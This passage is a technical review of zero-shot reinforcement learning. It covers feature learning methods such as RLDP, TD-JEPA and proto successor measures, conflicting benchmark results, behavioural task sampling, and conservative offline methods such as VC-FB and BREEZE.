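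Experiments by Zheng and colleagues also suggest that learning features from states further ahead helps. They compared Laplacian features with BYOL-γ, which learns features by predicting those of a state that the data-collecting policy reaches a random number of steps later. On the Walker and Cheetah, the two scored almost the same. On the goal-reaching tasks, BYOL-γ succeeded in 21 per cent of attempts in the large AntMaze, compared with 9 per cent for Laplacian features, and in 13 per cent when moving a cube, compared with 6 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, since BYOL-γ also takes the agent's action into account.

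**Latent prediction** keeps what the agent needs to predict its own future features. RLDP, the method that *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* proposes, works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the first state of a short recorded path into features.
2. A second network takes these features and the recorded actions, and predicts the features of each later state on the path.
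3. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the real states.

Predictions would be perfect if every state had the same features. The slowly updated copy prevents complete collapse, but in tests on data from random network distillation, the features of different states still became more alike during training. This shrinks the set of rewards that the features can express. RLDP therefore scales every feature vector to the same length and adds λ‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖² to the loss, where E[φφᵀ] is the matrix of average products of each pair of features and I is the identity matrix. A λ of only 0.01 was enough to stop the features from becoming more alike.

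RLDP learns its features without choosing any actions of its own, so actions missing from the data can't distort them. The RLDP paper reports that the method matches or beats more complex methods, and still works on some datasets with poor coverage where they fail.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee useful features, however. In the toy environment, a feature with values 0, 1 and 1 in s0, s1 and s2 has zero prediction loss, although it does not distinguish s1 from s2. From s0, its next value is 0 if the agent stays and 1 if it moves, and from s1 or s2 it is always 1. The extra term helps only when there is room for a second feature, because it can then reach zero only if all three states have different feature vectors.

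**TD-JEPA** predicts much further ahead, and under the agent's own policies rather than along recorded paths. In *TD-JEPA* (2025), Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues train two encoders. One, φ, describes the current state to the policy. The other, here called ψ, provides the features that express rewards. (Elsewhere ψ stands for successor features.) A predictor T estimates the discounted sum of ψ that the policy for task z will meet, by reducing

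‖T(φ(s), a, z) − ψ(s′) − γ T(φ(s′), a′, z)‖²,

where a′ is that policy's action in s′. A matching loss with the two encoders exchanged trains ψ. The policy chooses the action with the highest T · z and is optimal for rewards in the span of ψ if the predictions are exact.

This removes a weakness of ordinary successor features, whose separately chosen features may be hard to predict. But the feature with values 0, 1, 1 is also easy to predict, since s1 and s2 lead to the same future values of it. TD-JEPA also needs an orthonormality term to keep its features varied. FB is trained to predict the visits themselves, so a B that merged s1 and s2 would leave an error.

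With **auto-regressive features**, which Edoardo Cetin, Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2025, the finer features depend on the part of the task vector that the coarser ones have already determined. FB instead applies the same B to every reward. In a maze, for example, the first few numbers of the task vector could encode which side contains the reward, and the remaining features could describe that side in detail. Fixed features would have to divide their capacity between both sides. The task vector is no longer linear in the reward, so the earlier proof that linear codes need nearly one number per state does not apply, although two rewards with the same task vector still receive the same policy.

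**Proto successor measures**, which Siddhant Agarwal and colleagues also introduced in 2025, avoid fitting the reward at all. They describe the visits of every policy as

M(s, a, s′) = (Φ(s, a, s′) · y + b(s, a, s′)) × ρ(s′),

where ρ is again the share of each state in the data. Φ and b are the same for all policies, and only the list of numbers y identifies the policy. The agent learns Φ and b from the visits of many arbitrary policies, without sampling rewards. Given a reward, it searches for the y with the highest return, subject to the condition that no state has a negative number of visits.

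In the toy environment, the visits from s0 always add up to 10, so any policy's visits are (10, 0, 0) + y₁(−10, 10, 0) + y₂(−10, 0, 10) for some y₁ and y₂. Staying once and then moving to s2 gives 1, 0 and 9 visits, so y₁ is 0 and y₂ is 0.9. For the rewards 0, 1 and 2, the return is 10y₁ + 20y₂, and the search finds the best policy at y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1.

This method restricts the available policies instead of the rewards. With only y₂, for example, no reward could make the agent move to s1. The search also has to solve an optimisation problem for each new reward, and in practice it only penalises negative visits instead of ruling them out. Di Ventura and colleagues note that with continuous actions, as on most robots, the method only supplies features for universal successor features. The reward then has to fit those features.

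### Published scores that disagree

The same method can score very differently in different papers, which makes it hard to tell from benchmark scores which features work best. The table compares results from Zheng and colleagues with those Tu and colleagues obtained using least squares. The AntMaze and cube columns give success rates, and the Cheetah columns give the average return on the same four tasks (walking and running, forwards and backwards).

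| Features | Large AntMaze, Zheng | Large AntMaze, Tu | Moving a cube, Zheng | Moving a cube, Tu | Cheetah, Zheng | Cheetah, Tu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 9% | 8% | 6% | 20% | 125 | not tested |
| ICVF | 23% | 56% | 13% | 20% | 187 | 635 |
| HILP | 34% | 49% | 30% | 85% | 116 | 353 |
| FB | 25% | 52% | 2% | 50% | 271 | 624 |
| TD-JEPA | 14% | 51% | 8% | 20% | 185 | 669 |

FB's success at moving a cube is 2 per cent in one paper and 50.4 per cent in the other. Random variation can't explain the difference, because the standard deviation between training runs was about 1 percentage point in both. Zheng and colleagues used eight runs per method, and Tu and colleagues used three.

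The papers also differ in how they compute the task vector. Zheng and colleagues used 100,000 labelled transitions and Tu and colleagues used 10,000, but more labels should have raised Zheng and colleagues' scores, not lowered them. For FB, Zheng and colleagues gave extra weight to states with high rewards, whereas Tu and colleagues used ordinary least squares. This could affect FB's scores, but HILP, ICVF and TD-JEPA also show large gaps, and both papers used least squares for those methods. Easier tests are also unlikely to explain the gaps, since Laplacian features scored almost the same in both versions of AntMaze.

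Differences in pretraining are the most likely cause. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method from scratch because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. They trained each method for a million updates on these tasks and, for each domain, tuned how strongly the policy had to imitate the recorded actions. Tu and colleagues don't describe how they pretrained their representations, so their published settings are not enough to identify the cause.

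The disagreement adds to the doubts about one-step FB's lead over FB. One-step FB's average return of 378 on the Cheetah was the best in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, but plain FB reached 624 in Tu and colleagues' tests. One-step FB might also score higher in Tu and colleagues' set-up, but nobody has reported testing it there.

In both papers, HILP was the best of these five at moving a cube, and Laplacian features were the worst in the large AntMaze. The order of FB, ICVF and TD-JEPA is much less certain and depends on the type of reward, even within one paper. Across Tu and colleagues' 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, TD-JEPA had an average return of 614 and FB 553. On their nine OGBench domains, where the agent observed its own measurements, FB succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts and TD-JEPA in 33 per cent.

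## Which task vectors the policy is trained on

The features determine which rewards an agent can express, but the policy improves only on the rewards it is trained on. For successor features and FB, each training reward is φ(s) · z for some task vector z, so the rule for drawing z determines which rewards the policy is trained on. The simplest rule makes every direction equally likely. The agent draws d numbers from a normal distribution centred on 0 and divides them by the length of the resulting vector, which gives a random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.

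Bendib and colleagues argue that sampling task vectors uniformly is a poor choice, although it seems neutral for an agent that may face any reward. In their account, most random directions have little to do with anything a policy can achieve, so all policies earn nearly the same return and the agent can't learn which of them is better. They call this "signal dilution". They propose drawing task vectors from recorded behaviour instead, which raised scores by an average of 20 per cent in their tests. Their proof supports less than they claim, because it depends on how long the task vectors are. The experiments are more persuasive, although few recent FB agents use the baseline.

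### How much the return varies between policies

The feature occupancy ψ_π of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of features over an episode under π, averaged over starting states. (Successor features are the same sum starting from one particular state and action.) The policy's expected return for task z is ψ_π · z.

An agent can find a good policy for z only if good and bad policies earn different returns. Bendib and colleagues measure this difference by the variance of the return across policies, and then average the variance over random tasks. The calculation takes four steps:

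1. Let ψ̄ be the average feature occupancy of all the policies. For a fixed z, the variance of the return is the average of [(ψ_π − ψ̄) · z]² over policies.
2. Expanding the square gives a sum of terms Σ_ij z_i z_j, where Σ_ij is the covariance between components i and j of the feature occupancy.
3. Now average over z. When i and j differ, z_i z_j is as often positive as negative, so it averages 0. The squares z_i² always add up to 1, and no component is special, so each averages 1/d.
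4. Only the terms Σ_ii/d remain. They add up to the total variance of the feature occupancy divided by d.

The result holds for any weighting of the policies. In the toy environment, suppose each state has its own feature and three equally likely policies stay in s0, move to s1 or move to s2, with occupancies (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Each component has a variance of 22.2, so the total variance is 66.7. For the task (0, 0, 1), the returns are 0, 0 and 10, with a variance of 22.2. For a task that rewards all three states equally, every policy earns the same return and the variance is 0. Averaged over all task directions, the variance of the return is 66.7/3, or 22.2.

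Larger numbers show why d might matter. If every φ(s) has length 1 and the discount is 0.99, no feature occupancy can be longer than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the total variance can't exceed 100² = 10,000. The average variance of the return is then at most 200 when d = 50 and at most 10 when d = 1,000. These limits correspond to standard deviations of about 14 and 3, for returns that could in principle lie anywhere between −100 and 100.

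Bendib and colleagues derive the limit of zero by assuming that the environment has a fixed complexity, so that each added feature contributes less and less variance. This assumption is unnecessary for features of length 1, because the bound of 10,000/d shrinks to zero in any environment. As an empirical check, they computed the feature occupancies of 100,000 random stretches of recorded behaviour, with between 5 and 1,000 features, and found that the total variance divided by d fell rapidly as d grew. This result is less informative because, for features of a fixed length, the ratio has to fall whether or not the agent has any trouble learning.

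### What longer task vectors would fix

The factor 1/d comes from the length of z. Multiplying every task vector by √d multiplies every return by √d and every variance by d. The average variance then equals the total variance, which can be as high as 10,000 for any number of features. The optimal policies stay the same, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies.

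Adding 47 features that are 0 in every state to the toy environment leaves the total variance at 66.7 but lowers the average variance of the return from 22.2 to 66.7/50, or 1.3. The tasks are no less useful, because the first three numbers of a random 50-dimensional vector still point in a uniformly random direction. The agent therefore practises the same mixture of tasks as before, with smaller rewards.

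Small rewards can slow learning, because a newly initialised network's errors don't shrink with the rewards. Rescaling easily fixes this. The problem is also milder than the variance suggests, because Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. The proposition is therefore a good reason to avoid short task vectors, but not by itself a reason to avoid random directions.

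A better argument is that the direction of a task vector z affects how much returns vary between policies relative to the network's error in predicting them. Suppose that the feature occupancies of all policies vary equally along 5 of 50 directions and not at all along the other 45. A unit vector along one of the 5 directions gives returns whose variance is one-fifth of the total feature variance, while a uniformly random unit vector gives one-fiftieth on average. If the network's error depends only on the length of z, lengthening z magnifies the error as much as the differences in returns, so the aligned vector keeps its tenfold advantage. With 1,000 features and the same 5 useful directions, the advantage is 200-fold. Whether real networks make errors of this kind needs to be tested, because a network that learned to give no weight to the 45 useless directions would do no worse with random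 vectors.

Random directions are also far from any particular task. In 50 dimensions, a uniformly random vector lies within 60 degrees of a given vector about once in 10,000 draws. Bendib and colleagues draw 32 task vectors in each of a million policy updates, so roughly 3,000 of their 32 million vectors would come that close to a given test task. In 1,000 dimensions, practically none would. The policy network would have to generalise to the test task from training on tasks whose vectors, at least, are very different from its own.

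However, many random task vectors do produce distinct and useful behaviours, at least with 50 dimensions. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) looked for large collections of policies that all perform well but behave differently. As a first test, they drew 10,000 random task vectors for a trained FB agent with d = 50 and ran the resulting policies without further search. On two walking robots, in AntMaze and in a cube-moving environment, these policies showed a wider range of behaviours than 10,000 policy networks with random weights. They also scored higher than policies from an untrained FB network. The test did not include task vectors from recorded behaviour, so it does not show whether those would be better.

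### What earlier agents practised

Bendib and colleagues describe uniform sampling as the usual practice. That fits the first FB agents but not most later ones.

In 2021, Touati and Ollivier drew task vectors in uniformly random directions and used no encodings of recorded states. They scaled each vector by √d times a random number from a Cauchy distribution, which is usually small but occasionally enormous, instead of fixing its length at 1. They then compressed the vectors so that none entered the network longer than √d. They also noted that someone who knows which rewards are likely could draw task vectors for those instead.

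A year later, Touati and colleagues drew only half of their task vectors uniformly, from a sphere of radius √d, and took the other half from random recorded states. Their features also had length √d, so neither the features nor the task vectors introduced a factor that shrinks as d grows.

The half-and-half mixture became a common default. Jeen adopted it, as did *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026). Tirinzoni and colleagues added a third source of task vectors for their humanoid, the average of B over a motion recording. They note that in theory any distribution works if it can produce every direction on the sphere. In practice the choice determines where the network uses its limited capacity, so they used recordings and visited states to favour meaningful tasks and kept some uniformly sampled vectors to cover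 everything else.

Bendib and colleagues measured the 20 per cent gain against agents trained only on uniformly random tasks, whereas the usual mixture already takes half of its tasks from the data, as single recorded states. Their method extends this from single states to stretches of behaviour and drops the uniform half.

### Turning recordings into tasks

The method, behavioural task sampling, leaves the features and the policy-learning algorithm unchanged. It has five steps:

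1. **Cut up the recordings.** The researcher takes 10,000 subtrajectories, which are unbroken stretches of recorded behaviour with random starting points and lengths.
2. **Add up the features.** For each subtrajectory, the feature occupancy is φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …, up to its last state.
3. **Normalise.** Dividing this sum by its length gives a task vector of length 1.
4. **Fit a distribution.** A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted combination of bell-shaped clouds, is adjusted until it gives the 10,000 vectors the highest possible probability.
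5. **Train the policy.** Whenever the algorithm needs a task vector, it draws one from the mixture instead of from the sphere.

Step 3 produces the task vector z of length 1 for which the subtrajectory has the highest return. The return is the dot product of the subtrajectory's feature occupancy and z, which is largest when z points in the same direction as the occupancy.

A recording isn't necessarily the best behaviour for the task vector derived from it. Suppose a long recording in the toy environment shows the agent staying once in s0 and then moving to s2. Its feature occupancy is (1, 0, 9), and dividing this vector by its length, about 9.06, gives the task vector (0.11, 0, 0.99). The recording's return on this task is 9.06, but moving to s2 at once would give 9.94. An agent that practises the task should learn to skip the delay, so behavioural sampling differs from copying the data.

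The Gaussian mixture lets the agent practise tasks that lie between recorded ones. For example, if some recordings show slow walking and others show fast walking, a Gaussian that covers both can also produce task vectors for intermediate speeds. Adding Gaussians beyond about 20 made little difference, and using more than 10,000 subtrajectories brought almost no further gain.

FB-CPR also turns recordings into task vectors, but it uses motion capture of people. Bendib and colleagues use recordings of whatever behaviour an exploration algorithm produced. If their method works, useful practice tasks don't require recordings of human movement.

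### The experiments

Bendib and colleagues tested the method on the Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with four tasks for each robot and data from random network distillation. They used seven representations:

- an autoencoder
- a model that predicts the next state
- two compressed models, one of the one-step transitions and one of the successor measure
- BYOL, which predicts the features of the next state
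- BYOL-γ, which predicts the features of states further ahead
- FB

Each representation had 50 features unless the experiment varied their number, and each result is an average over five random seeds.

For every representation, they trained the features first, froze them, and then trained a policy with offline TD3. They did this for FB too, keeping only the features from B and training a new policy from scratch. This changes the original algorithm, but they report that it slightly improved FB's scores. The two versions of each agent have the same features, so the comparison isolates the effect of the task vectors used to train the policy.

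Behavioural sampling improved the average score by 20 per cent. The gain was largest on the Cheetah and for two representations, the autoencoder and the compressed model of one-step transitions. FB improved on all three robots. Seven representations on three robots make 21 comparisons, but Bendib and colleagues count 13 wins and two near-ties in 15 comparisons and don't explain the difference. The number of wins is therefore less reliable evidence than the average gain.

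The scores of the seven representations also moved closer together, mostly because the weakest ones improved. An agent with successor features can therefore score poorly partly because of the tasks it was trained on, even when its features are adequate. Comparing features under only one sampling rule can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the training tasks.

#### Comparing the sampling rules

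An ablation compared four ways of drawing the task vectors. The table gives the average score on each robot's four tasks.

| Source of task vectors | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the sphere | 464 ± 60 | 560 ± 42 | 634 ± 124 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 ± 37 | 488 ± 11 | 421 ± 30 |
| Subtrajectories, used directly | 512 ± 24 | 579 ± 25 | 678 ± 43 |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to subtrajectories | 579 ± 25 | 611 ± 23 | 704 ± 64 |

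The full method beat uniform sampling by 25 per cent on the Cheetah, 9 per cent on the Walker and 11 per cent on the Quadruped. The Cheetah result is clear, but the Quadruped gain of 70 points is smaller than the spread of 124 in the uniform agent's scores, so it could be due to chance.

Using the subtrajectories directly gave gains of 10, 3 and 7 per cent. More than half of the improvement on the Cheetah and Walker therefore came from the Gaussian mixture. Bendib and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of tasks the mixture produces. If they are right, some randomness helps, provided it stays close to recorded behaviour.

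Task vectors from whole trajectories did worse than uniform ones on the Walker and much worse on the Quadruped. Bendib and colleagues attribute this to whole trajectories mixing several behaviours, and to failure dominating the Quadruped's recordings because it often can't recover from a fall. Discounting may be another reason. A trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, but with a discount of 0.99 the first 300 carry 95 per cent of the weight, so a task vector from a whole trajectory mainly describes how the episode began. Subtrajectories start at random points, so they also capture what the robot does later.

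None of the four rules is the half-and-half mixture of uniform vectors and recorded states. Touati and colleagues' FB agent used that mixture in 2022 on the same 12 tasks, also with data from random network distillation, and its scores average 513 on the Cheetah, 654 on the Walker and 606 on the Quadruped. The mixture scored higher than behavioural sampling on the Walker and lower on the other two robots. This comparison is weak because the training settings differed and Bendib and colleagues don't name the representation behind their four rows. Still, it gives no reason to expect a gain as large as 20 per cent over the usual mixture.

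#### Adding uniform tasks back in

Bendib and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of the two kinds of task vector, from purely behavioural to purely uniform. For almost every representation, scores fell as the share of uniform vectors rose. The drop was large on the Cheetah and Walker but small on the Quadruped, where uniform sampling did nearly as well as behavioural sampling.

This is the best evidence that the uniform half of the usual mixture hurts performance. It also goes against Tirinzoni and colleagues' reason for keeping some uniform vectors, which was to cover a broader range of tasks. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, though, because all 12 test tasks reward behaviour that resembles the recordings, and uniform vectors take practice time away from that behaviour. The experiment didn't include unusual rewards, where any benefit of broader practice would show up.

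#### Raising the number of features

With uniform sampling, scores often dropped rapidly once the number of features, d, exceeded 100, and the Cheetah and Walker agents had almost completely failed by 750. With behavioural sampling, scores stayed fairly stable as d varied from 50 to 1,000.

Such failures could instead come from errors in the task vector computed at test time, which also tend to grow with d. But these errors can't easily explain the whole gap here, because both versions of an agent have the same features and infer the task from the same kind of labelled sample. The difference must come from how the policy learned to respond to task vectors, which supports Bendib and colleagues' general claim that the practice tasks matter more as d grows.

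The experiment doesn't show that dilution is the mechanism. As d rises, uniform vectors of length 1 both produce smaller differences in return and become less similar to the test tasks, and either effect could cause the failure. Bendib and colleagues report no test with uniform vectors of length √d, which would remove the first effect and leave the second. If such vectors prevented the collapse, rescaling would be enough and the recordings would be unnecessary. If the collapse remained, the direction of the task vectors would be the likely cause.

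It is also unclear whether going to 1,000 features helps in practice. More features can enlarge the span, so an agent that still performs well with them could in principle handle more rewards. But the behavioural agents' scores stayed roughly level as the number of features increased, which suggests that 50 were already enough for these 12 tasks.

### What recorded behaviour leaves out

Behavioural sampling assumes that future tasks resemble past behaviour, instead of treating all directions as equally likely. It is a prior over tasks, like the hand-written reward families in FRE, but it still covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, a limitation that Bendib and colleagues acknowledge.

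They also acknowledge that the method neglects behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. If one subtrajectory in a thousand shows a flip, about 10 of the 10,000 task vectors represent flipping. A mixture of 20 clouds may then include these 10 in a larger cloud for some other movement. Uniform sampling doesn't neglect flips in particular, although it may rarely produce a vector close to those for flipping. The agent could deliberately sample rare behaviours more often, but it would first have to distinguish useful ones from accidents.

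Penalties raise a related difficulty for behavioural sampling. In a four-room grid of 104 cells, a penalty for entering one cell calls for the same behaviour as an equal reward for entering any of the other 103, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. A short recording covers only a few cells, so its task vector is very different from the one for this reward. Touati and Ollivier's agent, trained on task vectors with uniformly random directions, reached a goal while avoiding a forbidden place. None of the test tasks for behavioural sampling requires the agent to avoid a place.

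The choice of tests favours the method more generally. Standing, walking, running, jumping and flipping are movements that a body can plausibly make, and Bendib and colleagues argue that people care about such tasks. This is reasonable for many uses, but it means that the policy is trained for likely rewards rather than all rewards. The experiments also use data from only one exploration algorithm, which collects varied behaviour by seeking out unfamiliar states. If the data came from a controller that repeats a single routine, nearly all the task vectors would represent that routine, and uniform sampling might work better.

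## What the offline data must contain

Recordings of a single repeated routine also lead the policy to overestimate the value of some actions, which better task sampling can't fix. To improve on the recorded behaviour, the policy has to compare actions, including many whose outcomes aren't in the data. Its estimates for those actions are unreliable, and it tends to choose the ones it overestimates.

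### How one unseen action distorts the rest

In the toy environment, let the rewards for s0, s1 and s2 be 0, 1 and −1, and suppose the data contain no move from s0 to s2. From s0, moving to s1 is worth 10, staying once and then moving to s1 is worth 9, and moving to s2 would be worth −10. The network still returns a value for moving to s2. If that value is 10.5, it is the highest of the three, so the policy moves to s2.

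The error then spreads to actions that the data does contain. The Bellman update for staying uses 0.9 times the value of the policy's next action, which gives 9.45 instead of 9. If the network keeps rating the unseen move 1.5 above staying, that move rises to 10.95, and the two values continue to climb towards 15 for the unseen move and 13.5 for staying. Staying then also has a higher value than moving to s1, even though the data shows exactly what staying does. The limit of 15 is the original gap of 1.5 divided by 1 − 0.9. With a discount of 0.98, a common choice for FB, the same gap would give 75.

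An offline agent can't try an action to find out that it overestimated the action's value, so the error can spread through later updates. Underestimates may make the policy miss a good action, but they don't spread in the same way, because the policy avoids those actions and their values stay out of the updates. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value therefore creates an upward bias, even when the estimates err in both directions.

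### Why a policy for every task is more exposed

An ordinary offline agent needs reliable value estimates only for behaviour that suits one reward, whereas a task-conditioned policy needs them for every task vector it trains on. Its many behaviours also involve a much wider range of actions.

In FB, the value of an action is F · z. If F is wrong by a vector e for some unseen action, the value is wrong by e · z, so an error that makes the action look bad for one task makes it look good for the opposite task. If e were the same for every z, the action's value would be too high for half of all task directions. An agent trained on one task might avoid overestimating the action by luck, but an agent trained on all directions can't. Because all tasks share F and B, inflated targets for some tasks can also distort the estimates for others.

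In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen observed this overestimation in a maze. FB's predicted values rose as they made the dataset smaller or less varied, while the resulting policies earned low returns. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports a related error on the Walker, even with varied data. The product F · B estimates visits, so it should never be negative, but FB produced many negative values and others that were far too large.

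### Penalising actions the data doesn't show

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen adapted a remedy from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a single-task offline algorithm that deliberately lowers the values of unseen actions. Their value-conservative version, VC-FB, adds this penalty to the FB loss:

α × [log Σₐ exp(F(s, a, z) · z) − F(s, a_D, z) · z].

Here a_D is the action recorded in state s, and training averages the penalty over recorded states and random task vectors. The first term is a smooth version of the highest action value in the state. For the inflated toy values of 13.5, 10 and 15, it is 15.2. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the highest values or by raising the value of the recorded action. If the recorded action already has a much higher value than the others, the two effects almost cancel and the values change little. With continuous actions, the agent estimates the sum in the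 first term from a few sampled actions.

The measure-conservative version, MC-FB, penalises predicted visits instead. It replaces both F · z terms with F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺), where s⁺ is a random recorded state, so the model predicts few visits to any state after an unfamiliar action. This lowers the action's value only if rewards are never negative, as the researchers assume. If every step in s2 gives a reward of −1, halving the predicted visits to s2 raises the value of going there from −10 to −5.

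A fixed α gave fragile results, so both versions adjust α during training. It stays near zero while the bracketed difference is below a set budget and grows when the difference exceeds that budget.

The main test used three ExORL datasets, collected with RND, DIAYN (an algorithm that learns a set of distinct skills) and purely random actions. For each robot or maze, the researchers drew 100,000 transitions at random from each dataset. They tested 17 tasks on the Walker, the Quadruped, the Jaco arm and a maze, and compared the zero-shot agents with CQL and TD3 agents trained on each task with its true reward. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale up to 1,000.

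| Data and task | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | CQL (knows the task) | TD3 (knows the task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND: Walker, walk | 184 | 446 | 247 | 138 | 210 |
| RND: Quadruped, stand | 134 | 331 | 171 | 167 | 119 |
| RND: maze, bottom left | 0 | 479 | 384 | 253 | 85 |
| DIAYN: Walker, walk | 251 | 262 | 260 | 147 | 150 |
| DIAYN: Quadruped, stand | 459 | 430 | 457 | 299 | 848 |
| DIAYN: maze, bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 799 |
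| Random: Walker, walk | 76 | 122 | 119 | 126 | 132 |
| Random: Quadruped, stand | 278 | 269 | 172 | 186 | 264 |

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen calculated overall scores using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. FB scored 99, MC-FB 136 and VC-FB 148. MC-FB reached 111 per cent of CQL's score and VC-FB 120 per cent, even though CQL was given the task in advance. They call this surprising, and they knew of no earlier multi-task offline agent that had beaten its single-task counterpart.

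Conservative training clearly improved FB, but the claim that it beats agents that know the task holds for CQL and not for TD3. Even the comparison with CQL is uneven, because CQL ran with a fixed α while VC-FB adjusted its own, and the researchers had found that this adjustment matters. They left TD3 out of the main comparison because its interquartile mean was below CQL's, but that measure discards many of TD3's high scores. TD3 did far better than VC-FB on some tasks, especially with the DIAYN data. A plain average of the published scores over all tasks and datasets is 191 for TD3, 156 for VC-FB and 120 for FB.

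The improvement came mostly from the smaller RND dataset, on which VC-FB scored 2.5 times as much as FB. On the full RND dataset, the two scored about the same, at 390 and 389. A larger sample from the same explorer is more likely to contain the policy action being evaluated, so the penalty has less to correct. The penalty did not lower the overall score there, but it increased training time from about 4 hours to 12.

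The amount of data matters a great deal. FB scored 821 for walking with the full RND dataset, compared with 184 with a sample of 100,000 RND transitions. Variety can matter more than quantity. VC-FB scored 446 for walking with the small RND sample but 145 with the full dataset of random actions.

Another variant applied the penalty only to task vectors for reaching recorded states. It scored 108, well below VC-FB. Bendib and colleagues found that practice tasks drawn from the data helped the policy, but the penalty seems to need a broader set of task vectors.

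### Keeping the policy near recorded actions

A penalty on values affects the policy only indirectly. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced BREEZE, a version of forward-backward (FB) representations with three changes, which also constrains the policy itself to stay close to the data.

The first is a network V(s, z) that estimates the highest value among the actions recorded in state s. It learns with the same lopsided loss as IQL. On ExORL, an estimate that is too low costs 99 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. BREEZE then trains F with an additional loss,

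[F(s, a, z) · z − r_z(s′) − γV(s′, z)]²,

where r_z is the reward that z represents. This term never asks for the value of an unseen action. The original FB loss remains, with next actions from a mixture of the data and the policy.

The second change is to the policy, which aims for the distribution

π(a | s, z) ∝ μ(a | s) × exp(α[F(s, a, z) · z − V(s, z)]).

Here μ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under the behaviour that produced the data, and α now controls how strongly the policy favours high values. The policy never selects an action with μ = 0, however high its estimated value. With the usual α of 0.05, an action valued 20 below V gets 37 per cent of the weight it would have at V, so small differences in value hardly move the policy away from the data. To favour high values more strongly, the agent samples up to 64 candidate actions and takes the one with the highest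 F · z.

A diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise, represents this distribution. The usual Gaussian policy has a single peak, so if some recordings pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy fitted to both may steer into the obstacle. A diffusion model can keep the two options separate. The third change replaces FB's networks with attention-based ones, because enlarging the original networks had not helped.

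The table averages BREEZE's results over four ExORL datasets, from RND, APS, Proto and DIAYN.

| Robot | Amount of data | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 100,000 transitions | 313 | 372 | 334 | 487 |
| Walker | Full datasets | 542 | 505 | 527 | 614 |
| Quadruped | 100,000 transitions | 252 | 245 | 242 | 414 |
| Quadruped | Full datasets | 531 | 492 | 551 | 620 |
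| Jaco arm | 100,000 transitions | 15 | 15 | 19 | 31 |
| Jaco arm | Full datasets | 24 | 26 | 25 | 92 |

BREEZE had the highest average in every row, and its lead on the Walker and Quadruped was larger with the small samples. It wasn't always ahead on individual datasets, scoring 181 to MC-FB's 240 on the Quadruped with a small Proto sample. HILP, which the researchers tested only on the full datasets, averaged 621 on the Walker, slightly more than BREEZE.

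The earlier penalties helped less in these tests. VC-FB again improved on FB on the Walker with little data, but it did not help on the Quadruped and did slightly worse than FB on both robots with the full datasets.

BREEZE's lead doesn't show how much each change contributed. With a Gaussian policy in place of the diffusion model, its Quadruped score on the RND data fell from 725 to 530, but its Walker score rose slightly. With FB's original networks, it still scored 80 on the Jaco arm, compared with 32 for FB, but it lost its lead on the Walker. The researchers did not test a version without V. BREEZE also takes longer to train, at about 20 to 39 hours for a million updates compared with 4 for FB, although it usually needs fewer than half as many updates.

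Both studies report each method's scores from the point in training where it did best on the test tasks. A user without test rewards couldn't choose that point, so every method's scores are probably somewhat inflated.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that whether pessimism stops an agent from generalising beyond its data depends more on the pattern of pessimism than on the amount. They consider tasks that are equivalent up to a symmetry, such as a two-jointed arm reaching inwards from different points on a circle. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that even extreme pessimism can leave generalisation intact if it treats equivalent situations alike. Milder pessimism that breaks the symmetry can harm generalisation much more.

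Gaps in the data can create this unevenness. If a robot's recordings contain many right turns and few left turns, a penalty on unseen actions will fall more heavily on left turns, even if the two are mirror images. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend training the policy to act consistently across symmetric copies of a state. They tested this method with IQL and CQL, so its value for FB is unknown.

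### Good behaviour in pieces, or missing altogether

A low score can result from two different problems with the data. The recordings may contain every step of a good behaviour, but not all in one recording. The agent then has to join parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Alternatively, a necessary step may be missing from all the recordings, and stitching cannot supply it.

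If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the best possible return is 20, but the toy dataset without the move to s2 supports a return of only 10, from moving to s1. A pessimistic agent takes the return of 10. A bolder agent might try the unseen action and earn 20, but it cannot learn from the data where that action leads.

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen tested stitching by removing every transition with a leftward action from the maze's RND data. The remaining data were still enough to reach both test goals. FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while VC-FB, which penalises such overestimation, reached both. Overestimation can therefore prevent stitching even when the data contain all the necessary transitions, and a penalty can fix this. The evidence is only a small demonstration, based on each method's best paths.

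Their benchmark scores help to separate the two problems in other cases. With the DIAYN data, TD3 scored 799 for reaching the bottom left of the maze, so the data must have contained the necessary steps or something close enough to them. FB, VC-FB and MC-FB all scored 0 on the same task, so missing data can't explain their failure, and the penalties in VC-FB and MC-FB did not fix it.

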